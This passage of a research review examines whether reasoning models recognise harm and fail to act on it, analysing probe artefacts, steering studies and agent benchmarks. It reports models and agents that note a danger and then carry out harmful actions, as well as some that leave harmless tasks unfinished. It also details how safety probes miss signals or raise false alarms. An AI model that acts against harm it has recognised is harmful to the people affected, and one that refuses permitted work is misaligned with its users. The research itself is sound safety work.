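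The refusal cliff suggests that the probe mostly tracks behaviour at the final token, where Yin and colleagues trained it. A probe that responded only to harmful topics should give high scores there, unless the harmfulness signal had also disappeared.

The plateau is still ambiguous, to a degree that depends on the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. If their cosine is 0.1, as in Llama 2, a shift along the harmfulness direction changes the projection onto refusal by only a tenth as much, so a high plateau is more likely to reflect refusal. If the directions nearly coincide, as in the tool study, a harmful topic alone could produce the plateau. Researchers could settle this by scoring traces on harmless requests that the model refuses. These traces should produce a high plateau if the probe detects refusal, but not if it detects harmfulness.

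If the plateau reflects only a harmful topic, the cliff may occur because the end-of-thinking tokens shift the model from representing the request to representing its response. The score could then drop even if there was no earlier intention to refuse for the attention heads to suppress. Zhao and colleagues found a similar change in chat models. Harmful requests that those models accepted looked harmful in the hidden states at the end of the instruction, but resembled other accepted requests at the end of the prompt, a few fixed tokens later.

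Yin and colleagues treat the plateau as evidence both that the model recognises harm and that it intends to refuse. The first claim is better supported. If the probes detect harmfulness, the plateau supports it directly. If they detect the intention to refuse, the plateau still supports it indirectly, since something about the request must have prompted the refusal signal. In either case, the unsafe answer looks like a failure to act on that recognition. The claim that the model was going to refuse until the last moment requires the plateau to reflect refusal, which Yin and colleagues' training data can't establish.

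### Outcomes and judged harm

The first-token probe of Ri and colleagues avoids this confound because its training data include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The confound therefore doesn't undermine their conclusion that the eventual outcome is often predictable before visible reasoning. Their conclusion also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that states group by behaviour just after the end of the prompt, which is the position of the first token.

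Because of the same feature, a low refusal score could mean either that the model missed the harm or that it recognised the harm and leaned towards complying anyway, and the probe cannot distinguish these two failures. This limit also applies to the refusal valley.

Yong and Bach's direction comes closest to measuring a judgment of harm. In their steering result, the model relabelled a harmful request as safe, which resembles part of the reply-inversion test. But the direction may also reflect the model writing the word "unsafe". Reversing the labels, so that the model had to write "safe" for a harmful request, would separate its judgment of harm from the word it writes.

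The finding that excuses lower this score still holds, with that qualification. Compliance also rose after the excuses, so both signals moved as they would if the model were failing to recognise the harm. But this does not show that the model no longer recognised it, because the score's starting level depends on which tokens define the direction.

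## Does the signal fade in long traces, or do the probes stop reading it?

A probe's score may fall along a reasoning trace because the hidden states carry less information about harm, which would be a recognition failure. It may also fall because the probe is less accurate on hidden states from later in the trace, which would be a measurement error. The score can fall in the same way in both cases.

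### The case for dilution

The simplest explanation for a real fade is dilution. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens with weights that add up to 1, so each new token can reduce the share that goes to the request. If a head attended evenly to everything, a 50-token request would get 5% of its attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 0.1% in a text of 47,000. Late hidden states get information about the request only through attention, so they would contain less and less of it as the trace grew. Longer thinking would then make a model less safe even if its reasoning contained no excuse for complying and no heads suppressed refusal.

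The main measurement suggesting that the signal fades comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), which reports that as traces grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the refusal component in Qwen3-14B fell for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. The paper measured refusal, so the model could still have recognised the harm. The contrast with harmless requests is also weaker evidence if those requests had little refusal signal to lose.

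Research on ordinary instructions gives dilution some support. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that models followed users' constraints less well as their traces got longer, possibly because the constraint was further from the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the trace helped, though it modestly reduced problem-solving accuracy. But a reminder just before the answer might help even if distance wasn't the cause.

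*When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured attention directly and found that reasoning usually reduced attention to the constraints in the prompt. The reduction was larger on average when reasoning made the model follow instructions less well. However, reasoning length did not meaningfully correlate with how well models followed instructions. Attention may therefore drop when a model starts to reason, without this drop causing more failures as the trace grows.

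The harm signal may also be diluted less than the signal from a typical constraint. An instruction to avoid commas might appear only once, but a trace about building a weapon keeps mentioning the weapon, so attention heads can pick up the harmful subject from nearby sentences without attending to the prompt. Dilution should therefore be worst when the text between the request and the answer is about something else. This could be why Zhang and colleagues still detected harm 2,500 tokens into harmful answers, which presumably stay on the subject.

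### Refusal after 200,000 tokens of filler

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested how prompt length affects models' behaviour. It added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to prompts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that use tools such as web search. In the main test, the filler was random tokens placed after the task. If dilution controlled refusal, every model should have refused less as the filler grew.

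Refusal rates changed differently across the four models. GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's began at about 80% and fell, though the final rate is given as about 10% in the abstract and as half the original in the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, then much more as the input approached the model's maximum length.

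These refusals are hard to interpret because some of the models were also losing the ability to do the tasks. With 200,000 tokens of filler, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Filler also differs from a reasoning trace because the model did not write it and it contains no plan for answering.

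In the two models tested, performance fell more slowly when the filler came before the task, which kept the task close to the model's response. That fits the idea that the distance between task and response matters, but it concerns performance more than refusal. The experiment is good evidence that length can change how often a model refuses, and it counts against a general rule that longer text weakens refusal.

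### Pooling and the running maximum

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that probes predicted harmful answers better when given more of the reasoning trace. Performance levelled off after about 1,000 tokens and did not decline. This seems to count against the signal fading, but the result depends on how the probe combines tokens.

Single-token readings jump between neighbouring tokens and predict harmful answers poorly. Pooling, which combines the readings from many tokens, predicts them much better. Taking the maximum reading gave an AUROC of 0.925, and averaging did almost as well at 0.913. Using only the last token did worse than either kind of pooling in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

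One reason may be that the useful information does not always appear at the same place in a sentence. *ReProbe* (2025) studied probes that track a model's uncertainty during reasoning and found that the most informative token was the last one in about 40% of steps and the first in 12.5%. Researchers who measure only at the ends of sentences, as Yong and Bach did, may catch the signal often but will sometimes miss it.

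To follow a trace, Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a running maximum. At each layer, a small network φ converts every token's hidden state into a list of features. For each feature, the probe keeps the highest value it has seen so far, then computes a weighted sum:

$$u_t=\max_{1\le i\le t}\phi(h_i),\qquad s_t=w^{\top}u_t+b.$$

The maximum applies to each feature separately. A final step combines the scores from several layers into one probability.

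Suppose there are two features, with weights 2 and −1 and no offset. The first feature is then evidence for a harmful answer and the second is evidence against it. Five tokens might give these scores:

| Token | Features | Score from this token alone | Running maximum | Score from running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | −0.5 | (0.2, 0.9) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.3 | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.7 |
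| 3 | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.7 |
| 5 | (0.2, 1.5) | −1.1 | (0.8, 1.5) | 0.1 |

The evidence for harm nearly disappears at token 3, but the pooled score stays at 0.7. It falls at token 5 only because the second feature reaches a new high. With a running maximum, new evidence against harm can lower the score, but the loss of earlier evidence for harm cannot. If the harmfulness signal vanished after 1,000 tokens, the pooled score could still stay level, as the measured performance does.

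A running average is also slow to show a late fade. If a token-level score is 0.9 for 2,700 tokens and 0.1 for the next 300, the average is still 0.82. Averaging only the most recent scores, perhaps those of the last 50 tokens, would smooth out the jumps without counting older ones.

These probes also predict whether the answer will be harmful, so their scores reflect both how harmful the request is and how the model will respond. On average, the scores fell clearly at the start of thinking when the model went on to answer safely. That drop may just reflect that the model is going to refuse.

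### Probes trained on short text

Some probes fail on long text even though the information they need is available. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested the probes on harmful requests embedded in very large amounts of code.

A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. The probe's averaging diluted the signal, because a few harmful lines counted for almost nothing beside the code. A probe that learned which tokens to weight more heavily still missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Another probe of that type, trained on data that included long prompts, missed only 1.3%.

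The retrained probe shows that the model's hidden states already contained the information needed to detect the harm. However, the probe could read the tokens of the request itself, where dilution has no effect, so the result does not show that hidden states hundreds of thousands of tokens later still represent the harm.

Probes based on maximums made the opposite error. Several caught almost all of the long attacks, but one of these raised false alarms on 82% of the harmless long prompts. Length alone can raise such a probe's score, because every extra token is another chance for a spuriously high value. If one token in 1,000 crosses the threshold by chance, a 100-token text triggers a false alarm about 10% of the time and a 1,000-token text about 63% of the time.

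In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained probes to predict which tenth of a reasoning trace a token came from. The training traces had at most 16,000 tokens. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time on new traces of similar length, but only 21.2% of the time on longer ones. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

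Progress probes are unusually hard to generalise to longer traces, because token 8,000 is halfway through a trace of 16,000 tokens but only a quarter of the way through one of 32,000. The harmfulness of a request does not depend on trace length, so a harm probe might generalise better. But the result also shows that hidden states contain information about position. If a probe's harmfulness direction overlaps with directions that change with position, its score will drift along the trace even if the model's representation of harm stays the same.

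Changing the dataset can cause even larger errors. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe for Gemma-4-12B on one safety dataset and tested it on another, Aegis. Its AUROC was 0.307, which is worse than guessing. They then left the probe unchanged and trained a second classifier on the shape of its scores over time in Aegis examples. This classifier reached 0.933. The probe's scores still contained the information needed to tell the cases apart, even though they tended to rank them in the wrong order.

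### Averages over traces of different lengths

Even an accurate probe can produce a misleading average if some traces end before others. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. The probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant when easy and hard problems were measured separately. Its predictions seemed to get worse later in the trace because the model had already finished many of the easier problems, reducing the number of traces from 1,500 after four tokens to 566 after 512.

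The same effect could produce an apparent fade in safety data. Suppose half the traces end in refusal, score 0.9 throughout and finish after 500 tokens, while the other half end in compliance, score 0.5 throughout and run to 3,000. The average falls from 0.7 to 0.5 after token 500, even though the score within each trace stays constant. Researchers can avoid this by following only traces that all reach a given length. The clipping experiment by Yin and colleagues also avoids it, because it shortens the same traces. However, the higher refusal rate after clipping could be due either to less dilution or to the removal of an excuse for complying.

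Rescaling traces to a common length keeps every trace in every average but hides the number of tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues plotted their results by percentage of the trace and by token count, and the two plots gave nearly opposite impressions. By percentage, predictions of mathematical errors were close to their best after 5% of the trace, while predictions of harmful answers improved gradually. By token count, predictions of harmful answers levelled off near 1,000 tokens, while predictions of mathematical errors were still improving at 4,000. The mathematics traces varied sixfold in length, so the same number of tokens could be a large share of one trace and a small share of another.

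Averaging can also turn sudden changes into a gradual decline. Suddenly dropping scores in ten traces might each go from 0.9 to 0.1 in one step, the first after a tenth of the trace, the second after two tenths, and so on. Their average would fall steadily, as dilution would predict, even though no individual score fades gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that a reasoning model could decide to refuse anywhere along the trace, so individual curves are worth plotting beside the average.

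### Layers and labels

The choice of layers can also change the shape of a curve. *First Token Matters* averages its refusal projections over all layers, and a few layers with large projections can dominate this average. If the projections in three layers are 1, 2 and 12, the average is 5. If the 12 falls to 3, the average drops to 2, even though the other two layers haven't changed.

Layer choice seems less important for simply detecting harmful answers. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained pooled probes on one layer at a time, the AUROC was 0.64 at the first layer but stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 from layer 8 to layer 26. But a layer that works well on whole texts may not be equally reliable at every point in a trace. Chua and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are close together in one layer and nearly perpendicular in another, so probes at different layers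 could track different signals in the same trace.

Probe scores also depend on how finely the sentences are labelled. *HarmThoughts* sorts sentences from harmful traces into 16 categories, such as giving the user a benign motive, breaking a harmful task into steps or noting a risk. Linear probes reached a macro F1 above 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful from safe sentences, but between 0.46 and 0.50 with all 16 categories. Macro F1 gives every category equal weight, however rare it is.

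Part of the fall is expected, because choosing among 16 options is harder than choosing between two. The correct category was among the probes' top five guesses about 97% of the time, so the hidden states contained much of the detail. Still, a probe that detects harm in general may not identify the kind of sentence that moved its score. A dip in the middle of a trace could mean that the model recognises the harm less, or only that it has written several sentences about safer alternatives.

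The categories also depend on what comes later in the trace. *HarmThoughts* counts "This activity is illegal" as safety-preserving if the model then refuses and as harmful if it complies. A probe trained on these labels therefore learns a sentence's role in the trace, which is different from whether the model recognises the request as harmful.

The labels also suggest that often no excuse will appear shortly before a drop in score. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful instructions or planning, the five sentences before that point contained no safety concern or justification. An earlier excuse could still have had an effect, but averaging scores around excuses would leave many unsafe traces unexplained.

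### Telling a fade from a failing probe

Counting a probe's missed detections and false alarms separately can help distinguish a fading signal from a measurement problem. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) does this for models that reason in a series of vectors instead of words. It compares 1,000 "armed" examples, set up to produce misaligned reasoning, with 1,000 ordinary ones. Over six reasoning steps, the number of armed examples the probes missed rose from 113 to 437, while the number of ordinary examples they classified correctly barely changed, from 906 to 917.

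*Ulterior Motives* takes this as confirmation that the armed states had become more like ordinary ones. A uniform drop in all scores is a poor alternative explanation. It would also increase the misses without harming accuracy on ordinary examples, but it should have removed most of the false alarms. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a drop large enough to cause 437 misses would have reduced the false alarms from 94 to about 9, but there were 83.

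The signal in the armed examples could still have moved to a direction that the probes did not measure. A direct way to test this is to train a new probe on the same contrast at each depth. If the new probe separated the groups as well as before, the information would still be present and the old probe would have stopped detecting it. If neither a linear nor a more flexible probe could separate them, a real fade would be much more likely. For reasoning traces, this test would need harmful and harmless requests with traces of the same length, measured at the same inserted tokens so that the wording did not vary.

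Even if the harmfulness signal does fade, it may do so after the model has settled on an answer, in which case the fade would have little to do with why the model complied. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced errors into individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. The drop was largest for steps 70–85% of the way through the chain, and later steps mattered little or even reduced confidence. The models had no special training in reasoning and their chains were short, about six steps for school mathematics, so the percentages may not apply to traces of thousands of tokens.

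### How a cliff and a valley can coexist

The refusal cliff and the refusal valley seem to disagree about where the important change occurs. Yin and colleagues found a high plateau followed by a sudden drop, while Ri and colleagues found that the two outcomes are hardest to tell apart in the middle. The shapes are compatible because one describes the level of a score and the other describes the separation between two groups. These invented refusal scores produce both:

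| Prompts | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answered | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gap between them | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The gap narrows and then widens (a valley), while the score for answered prompts rises to 0.8 and then drops to 0.1 (a cliff). If those prompts had scored 0.6 just before thinking began, the same series would also contain the first-token drop that *First Token Matters* describes.

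A valley alone cannot show whether the signal has faded. If the refused prompts scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 and the answered ones 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the gaps would be the same, but both groups would have low scores in the middle and there would be no cliff. The measure that Ri and colleagues use also divides the separation by the spread within each group, so it is even less informative about the level of the scores.

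The example also suggests a simpler reason why the safer models of Yin and colleagues show little or no cliff. Their curves average over all harmful requests, both refused and answered. In the first table, if a share $r$ of the prompts end in refusal, the average falls by $0.7(1-r)$ between the middle and the end. The average would drop by 0.49 for a model that refuses 30% of requests and by only 0.07 for one that refuses 90%, even if every answered request had an identical cliff. Averaging only the answered requests would show whether the safer models lack a cliff or just comply less often.

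Real traces may not follow this arithmetic. Separate studies have found a cliff and a valley in the distilled 8B model, so researchers could test this by applying both measures to the same set of traces from that model.

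## Does recognising harm cause the model to refuse?

A harmfulness signal could last to the final token of a long trace and still have no effect on the answer. The model would then comply with harmful requests however clearly its hidden states marked them as harmful, and strengthening the signal would not make it safer. If the signal does cause refusal, an unsafe answer more likely means that something weakened or overrode the signal.

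### Readable and controlling information

Information is readable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. It is controlling if changing it changes what the model does.

Researchers can steer a model's hidden states to test whether recognising harm controls its behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same, they need to check that the steering changed the model's judgment of harm, and that another change of the same size could have altered the behaviour. If the behaviour changes, they need to compare the effect with that of steering in a random direction, because any large disturbance can affect a model's output.

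*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made all of these comparisons in Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Each scenario gave the model a task, some facts and a choice of tool calls. The model either judged a proposed action, answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or chose the next action itself. The study focused on actions that the tools could carry out but the stated policy prohibited, for example because consent was missing. In 16 of 60 such test scenarios, Qwen correctly answered BLOCK when judging the action but still preferred it when choosing what to do. Mistral did this in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

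The information needed to block the action was still readable from the hidden states when the model chose what to do. The researchers trained a probe on hidden states from the judging task and applied it unchanged to states from the choosing task, in types of scenario it had not seen. They also removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK from the prompts. The AUROC reached 0.875 in Qwen, 0.840 in Gemma and 0.756 in Mistral, but these are the best values over all layers, so they somewhat overstate the probe's performance.

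In a separate, easier test, one Qwen probe ranked the states from the choosing task perfectly, but its balanced accuracy was 50% with its original cutoff and 97% with a new one. The probe's scores had shifted between tasks, but the information was still there. A similar shift along a reasoning trace can make a signal seem to fade.

### Changing the judgment without changing the action

To test for control, Chen and colleagues computed the direction that changes the stated judgment fastest, as measured by

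$$m_J=\log p(\text{ALLOW})-\log p(\text{BLOCK}).$$

They computed another direction for the action, using a score that compares the prohibited tool call with its alternatives. They then added each direction, scaled to the same size, to the hidden state of the last prompt token in new scenarios. The judgment direction changed the action score only 2.1% as much as the action direction did in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral. These percentages ignore the sign of the change, which in Gemma slightly favoured the prohibited action.

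The researchers also put both tasks into one text, in which the model first judged the action and then chose. They added the judgment direction just before the word BLOCK, kept that word fixed, and measured the effect on the later choice. Positive numbers are shifts towards safety:

| Model | Shift in judgment | Shift in later action from the judgment direction | Shift in later action from the action direction |
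|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.17 | 0.0009 | 0.0435 |
| Gemma3-27B | 18.73 | −0.0001 | 0.2118 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 6.03 | 0.0013 | 0.0944 |

The shift of 4.17 in Qwen multiplies the odds of BLOCK over ALLOW by about 65. The action score is on a different scale because it averages over the tokens of a tool call, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. In every model, the judgment direction affected the later action no more reliably than a random direction did.

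Judgment and action might each involve many directions, so Chen and colleagues also compared a set of 16 directions for judgment with a set of 16 for action. In the layers the paper highlights, the two sets overlapped by only 0.9–3.3%, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Sets computed from different halves of the data for the same task overlapped by 42–55%, so noise does not explain the low overlap between judgment and action.

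This is strong evidence that changing what the model is about to say about an action need not change what it does, but weaker evidence about recognition. The judgment direction is constructed to raise the probability of BLOCK quickly, so it might promote the word without changing the model's assessment. Zhao and colleagues designed their reply-inversion test to examine this possibility.

The researchers partly addressed this by swapping the hidden state before the judgment between violating and permitted versions of the same scenario. These swaps also barely affected the action when the written judgment was kept fixed. But each swap changes the hidden state at only one position. When choosing an action, the model can still attend to the policy in the prompt, so it may recognise the violation again without using the state behind its earlier judgment.

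The written judgment had much more influence. Putting BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt moved the action score towards safety by 0.10–0.15. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the model's preferred label, and the researchers gave the model the new label before it acted. Those swaps shifted the action score by 0.13, while swaps that left the label unchanged had almost no effect.

A conclusion written in a reasoning trace may similarly affect the answer more than the hidden state that produced it. The experiment did not test this, because the models generated no trace before acting. Safety in the experiment also meant compliance with a stated policy, and a model may handle policy violations differently from the harmful requests that developers train it to refuse.

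### Recognition and execution in three model families

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) computed two axes in the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The recognition axis separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the execution axis tracks refusal. The axes point in nearly opposite directions in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, but in deep layers their similarity approaches that of two random directions.

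To test the recognition axis, the researchers wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, half asking for a story and half for instructions. One asked about getting someone to sleep, which Llama normally answered with advice about darkness, quiet and comfort. Steering along the recognition axis made all three models interpret such prompts as harmful more often, but only two of them usually refused as a result:

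| Model | Harmful interpretations without steering | Harmful interpretations with steering | Share of the steered interpretations that led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

Raising recognition caused Mistral and Qwen to refuse most of the ambiguous prompts. Llama refused only 4 of the 100. It usually wrote something dark or harmful and added a warning, which Wu and colleagues describe as knowing without acting.

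Llama's behaviour may be less of a failure than that suggests, because half the prompts asked for stories, and a model does not need to refuse to write a grim story about the sea. The researchers note that these inputs did not strictly break any rule. Refusal rates for the instruction prompts alone would be a better test of whether Llama fails to act on recognised harm.

Steering along the execution axis made the models refuse harmless prompts, but the rates again differed between model families. Llama refused 96% of prompts from one collection of harmless prompts and 64% from another, compared with 42% and 6% for Mistral and 18% and 28% for Qwen. When the refusal mechanism was disabled, even very strong steering towards recognition produced no refusals. This shows that recognition needs some other mechanism to cause a refusal, but not that recognition and refusal are disconnected in an intact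 model.

Wu and colleagues also found that, in the last layer, Llama's execution axis favours words such as "legal" and Mistral's favours "warning", while Qwen's mostly favours fragments of computer code. They conclude that Llama controls refusal through explicit concepts and Qwen through a more distributed representation. They tested only one model per family, so it is hard to know whether this difference is a family trait or a result of how each model was trained.

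### Why a small overlap does not rule out control

Recognising harm can cause a refusal even when the harm and refusal directions are perpendicular at one layer, because a later layer can use the harm coordinate to change the refusal coordinate. Suppose a hidden state has a harm coordinate of 3 and a refusal coordinate of 0, and the next layer adds 2 to the refusal coordinate whenever the harm coordinate exceeds 2. Lowering the harm coordinate to 1 would then prevent the refusal. Wu and colleagues treat the low similarity in deep layers as evidence that recognition has become independent of refusal, but similarity only compares the two directions within a single layer.

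Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with questions that have no valid answer. Models often answer these questions anyway, such as when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Across 11 models, one direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939. Its cosine similarity with the direction for refusing harmful requests averaged only 0.087.

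Steering along the recognition direction nevertheless changed whether models pointed out that a question was invalid. In the settings with the clearest effects, the share of responses that changed was 33–52 percentage points higher than when steering along a random direction. The models almost never used ordinary refusal wording for these questions, so this behaviour probably comes from a mechanism other than safety refusal. Similarly, a harmfulness direction that is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction could still affect what the model does.

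A relatively large overlap between judgment and action directions can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found the largest overlap in their comparison, 7.1%, in a late layer of Gemma, but steering along the action direction there had almost no effect.

### What would make both steering results true

Yong and Bach restored refusals by making the model perceive a request as more harmful after it had made an excuse to comply, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the model's judgment of harm with little effect on whether it refused. The results may differ because the studies used different models. Yong and Bach's reasoning model, s1.1-7B, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same chat model that refused in 94% of the cases where steering led it to a harmful interpretation. A result from this model may not apply to Llama.

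Training s1.1-7B to reason changed its response to harmful prompts. Before either model began to respond, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pointed strongly against compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it. The steering result suggests that recognising harm still contributes to refusal after this training, but less than before.

The experiments also differed in whether the intervention could change the model's written reasoning. Yong and Bach steered every layer at every step after the excuse, so the steering could change what the model wrote next. Chen and colleagues changed a single hidden state and kept the written judgment fixed. If recognition affects the answer mainly by changing what the model writes, keeping the judgment fixed would have prevented most of that effect. This would also explain why changing the written judgment had a large effect.

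Strong steering might also cause refusals that the signal would not cause at its normal strength. To separate these explanations, researchers could steer s1.1-7B just enough to restore the signal to its level before an excuse weakened it. They could do this once with the rest of the trace fixed and once with the model free to rewrite it.

### Agents that say stop and then go ahead

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the link between recognising harm and acting on it in longer tasks, using models that operate a computer through screenshots. In each of 600 tasks, the danger comes from a combination of facts on different screens. For example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another notes that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The researchers checked server logs to see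 whether the agent confirmed the booking.

The open-weight and flagship general-purpose models confirmed the harmful action in 71–92% of tasks without thinking and in 18–52% with thinking. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rates fell to 1–22%. Claude and GPT models confirmed the harmful action in at most 3.6% of tasks, but several of them left many harmless tasks unfinished.

To test whether the models could recognise the harm, Zhou and colleagues showed them all the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. With thinking enabled, two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3-Flash answered STOP on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless versions. Yet when acting, they carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered STOP on 81–89% of these.

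That last figure is high partly because the models answered STOP on nearly every harmful task. It is more informative to compare tasks by the model's answer. The agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out 48% of the harmful tasks on which the model had answered STOP, and 93% of those on which it had answered PROCEED. The PROCEED group had only 29 tasks, but the other two models showed the same pattern. Recognising harm when asked is therefore associated with safer action, though it often doesn't prevent harm.

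The agents' reasoning also shows them recognising harm without refusing. In 81–87% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the agent wrote down the conflict before confirming. In one run, it noted that an ointment containing paraffin was dangerous for a man who smoked in bed and concluded that "the task should not be done", but it ordered the ointment three steps later.

### Lost or unused at the moment of commitment

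Zhou and colleagues then replayed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's runs up to the page where the next click would confirm the action, and asked the model whether to carry it out. If the crucial fact about the person was on that page, the model answered STOP in 29% of harmful tasks without thinking and 45% with thinking. If the model had read the fact earlier, in an email, it answered STOP in only 2–3% without thinking and 9–14% with thinking.

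The replays left out runs in which the agent had already stopped. This should lower these figures somewhat, but it cannot explain most of the drop. When it saw all the pages together, the same model had answered STOP on 88% of the harmful tasks that it carried out with thinking.

When the fact came from an earlier email, the agent had mostly lost the recognition by the time it acted, or had never formed it. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that the agent fails to carry the fact from one screen to the next. The agent received only the current screenshot, the previous two, and its earlier visible replies. In many runs, the email and any earlier reasoning about it had probably dropped out of the input. The man who smoked in bed may have received his ointment because the model's own warning was no longer in the input.

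In a single reasoning trace, by contrast, everything the model has written normally stays in its input, so the low STOP rate for facts in an email is poor evidence that a harmfulness signal fades over a long trace.

When the fact was on the current page, the agent with thinking confirmed 64% of these harmful actions if the researchers let it continue, but only 37% if they asked the question first. This suggests that in about a quarter of cases, the agent could recognise the problem from the page but would have gone ahead without the question. In many others, it failed to recognise the problem even when asked.

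All of this evidence is written answers and actions. The hidden states might have contained a harmfulness signal when the model answered that it should proceed, or they might have lacked one until the question was asked.

### Rating harm and choosing it anyway

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) casts the model as a manager who must choose between an option that meets a target but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. In control scenarios, the harm affects only cheap, replaceable objects. Each scenario fits in one prompt, so facts dropping out of the input cannot explain the results.

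The models rated harm much as people did. The 7-point scale ran from 1 (the option that meets the target is much more harmful) through 4 (neither option is worse) to 7 (the safe option is much more harmful). For the human-harm scenarios, people's ratings averaged 2.14, and the models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99. For the control scenarios, people's ratings averaged 4.00, and the models' averages ranged from 3.61 to 5.17.

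The models' choices differed much more than their harm ratings. Qwen3-8B, which had given the most severe ratings of any model, chose the safe option in only 6.9% of the human-harm scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4, which had given the mildest, chose it in 95.9%. Qwen3-8B's average rating of 1.07 means it can have rated at most about 2% of scenarios as neutral or better, so misjudged scenarios cannot explain why it so rarely chose the safe option.

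Recognised harm still had some influence, since every model avoided harm more often when the harmful option affected 15% of people instead of 5%. But when Simhi and colleagues added an instruction that only the goal mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of safe choices fell from 56% to below 1%. They conclude that the models perceive harm but give it too little priority.

This is behavioural evidence for action failure, but the models had to choose between two options that each had a drawback, and refusing to choose counted as a mistake. A model that picks the harmful option may be weighing harm against a goal, which is different from answering a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

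In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) came closer to testing ordinary refusal by asking five open-weight models to analyse a harm and, separately, to help commit it. The share of cases in which a model both identified the harm and gave substantial help ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for surveillance. So recognising harm may lead to refusal for some kinds of harm but only rarely for others, perhaps because safety training covered them unevenly.

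### Does the question create the judgment?

A model that calls an action harmful when asked may not have made that judgment while acting. The question prompts it to look for harm, and it can form the judgment only then. Bugaud's prompts went further and asked the model to identify the harm, which implied that there was some. The same objection applies to the safety labels that Yong and Bach asked reasoning models to give. If the objection is right, these comparisons overstate how often models act despite having recognised harm.

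The replayed runs in *SEAM* partly support the objection, because asking the question changed what the agent did next and so was not a neutral measurement. The question may have created the judgment, or it may have given an existing judgment more influence by getting the model to write it down, as the effect of the written BLOCK suggests.

The objection is strongest for models without thinking. In 98.8% of the runs where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out a harmful task without thinking, it didn't mention the crucial fact. When asked about the pages, the models without thinking answered STOP on 62–73% of harmful tasks, but also on 38–44% of harmless ones. Many of those STOP answers look like general caution prompted by the question.

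The objection is much weaker for agents that write down the danger without being asked and then confirm the action, because their judgment plainly came first, at least in the text. The probe results of Chen and colleagues also count against the objection, since the safety information was readable while the model was choosing an action and nobody had asked for a judgment. But the probe may have detected the facts a judgment would be based on, such as a missing approval, before the model had drawn a conclusion from them.

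Hidden states from the replayed runs could help show whether the agent recognised the harm before it was asked or only because it was asked. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish harmful tasks from their harmless versions, using hidden states from just before the question. If the probe succeeded on runs where the agent would have gone ahead with the harmful task, the information was present before the question. If the difference appeared only after the question, the question probably produced the judgment. The same test would work partway through a reasoning trace, with one copy of the trace continuing normally and another interrupted by a question about harm.

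## What successful and failed repairs say about the cause

Repairs offer another way to test the two accounts. If a model recognises harmful requests and only fails to act on this, a little training should make it refuse them. It should also keep answering harmless requests, because it can already tell the two apart. If the model does not recognise the harm, a little training can't teach it much about which requests are dangerous. It may learn to refuse only requests like those in the training data, or it may start refusing many harmless requests too.

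The test therefore needs both the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate.

### Restoring refusal with very few examples

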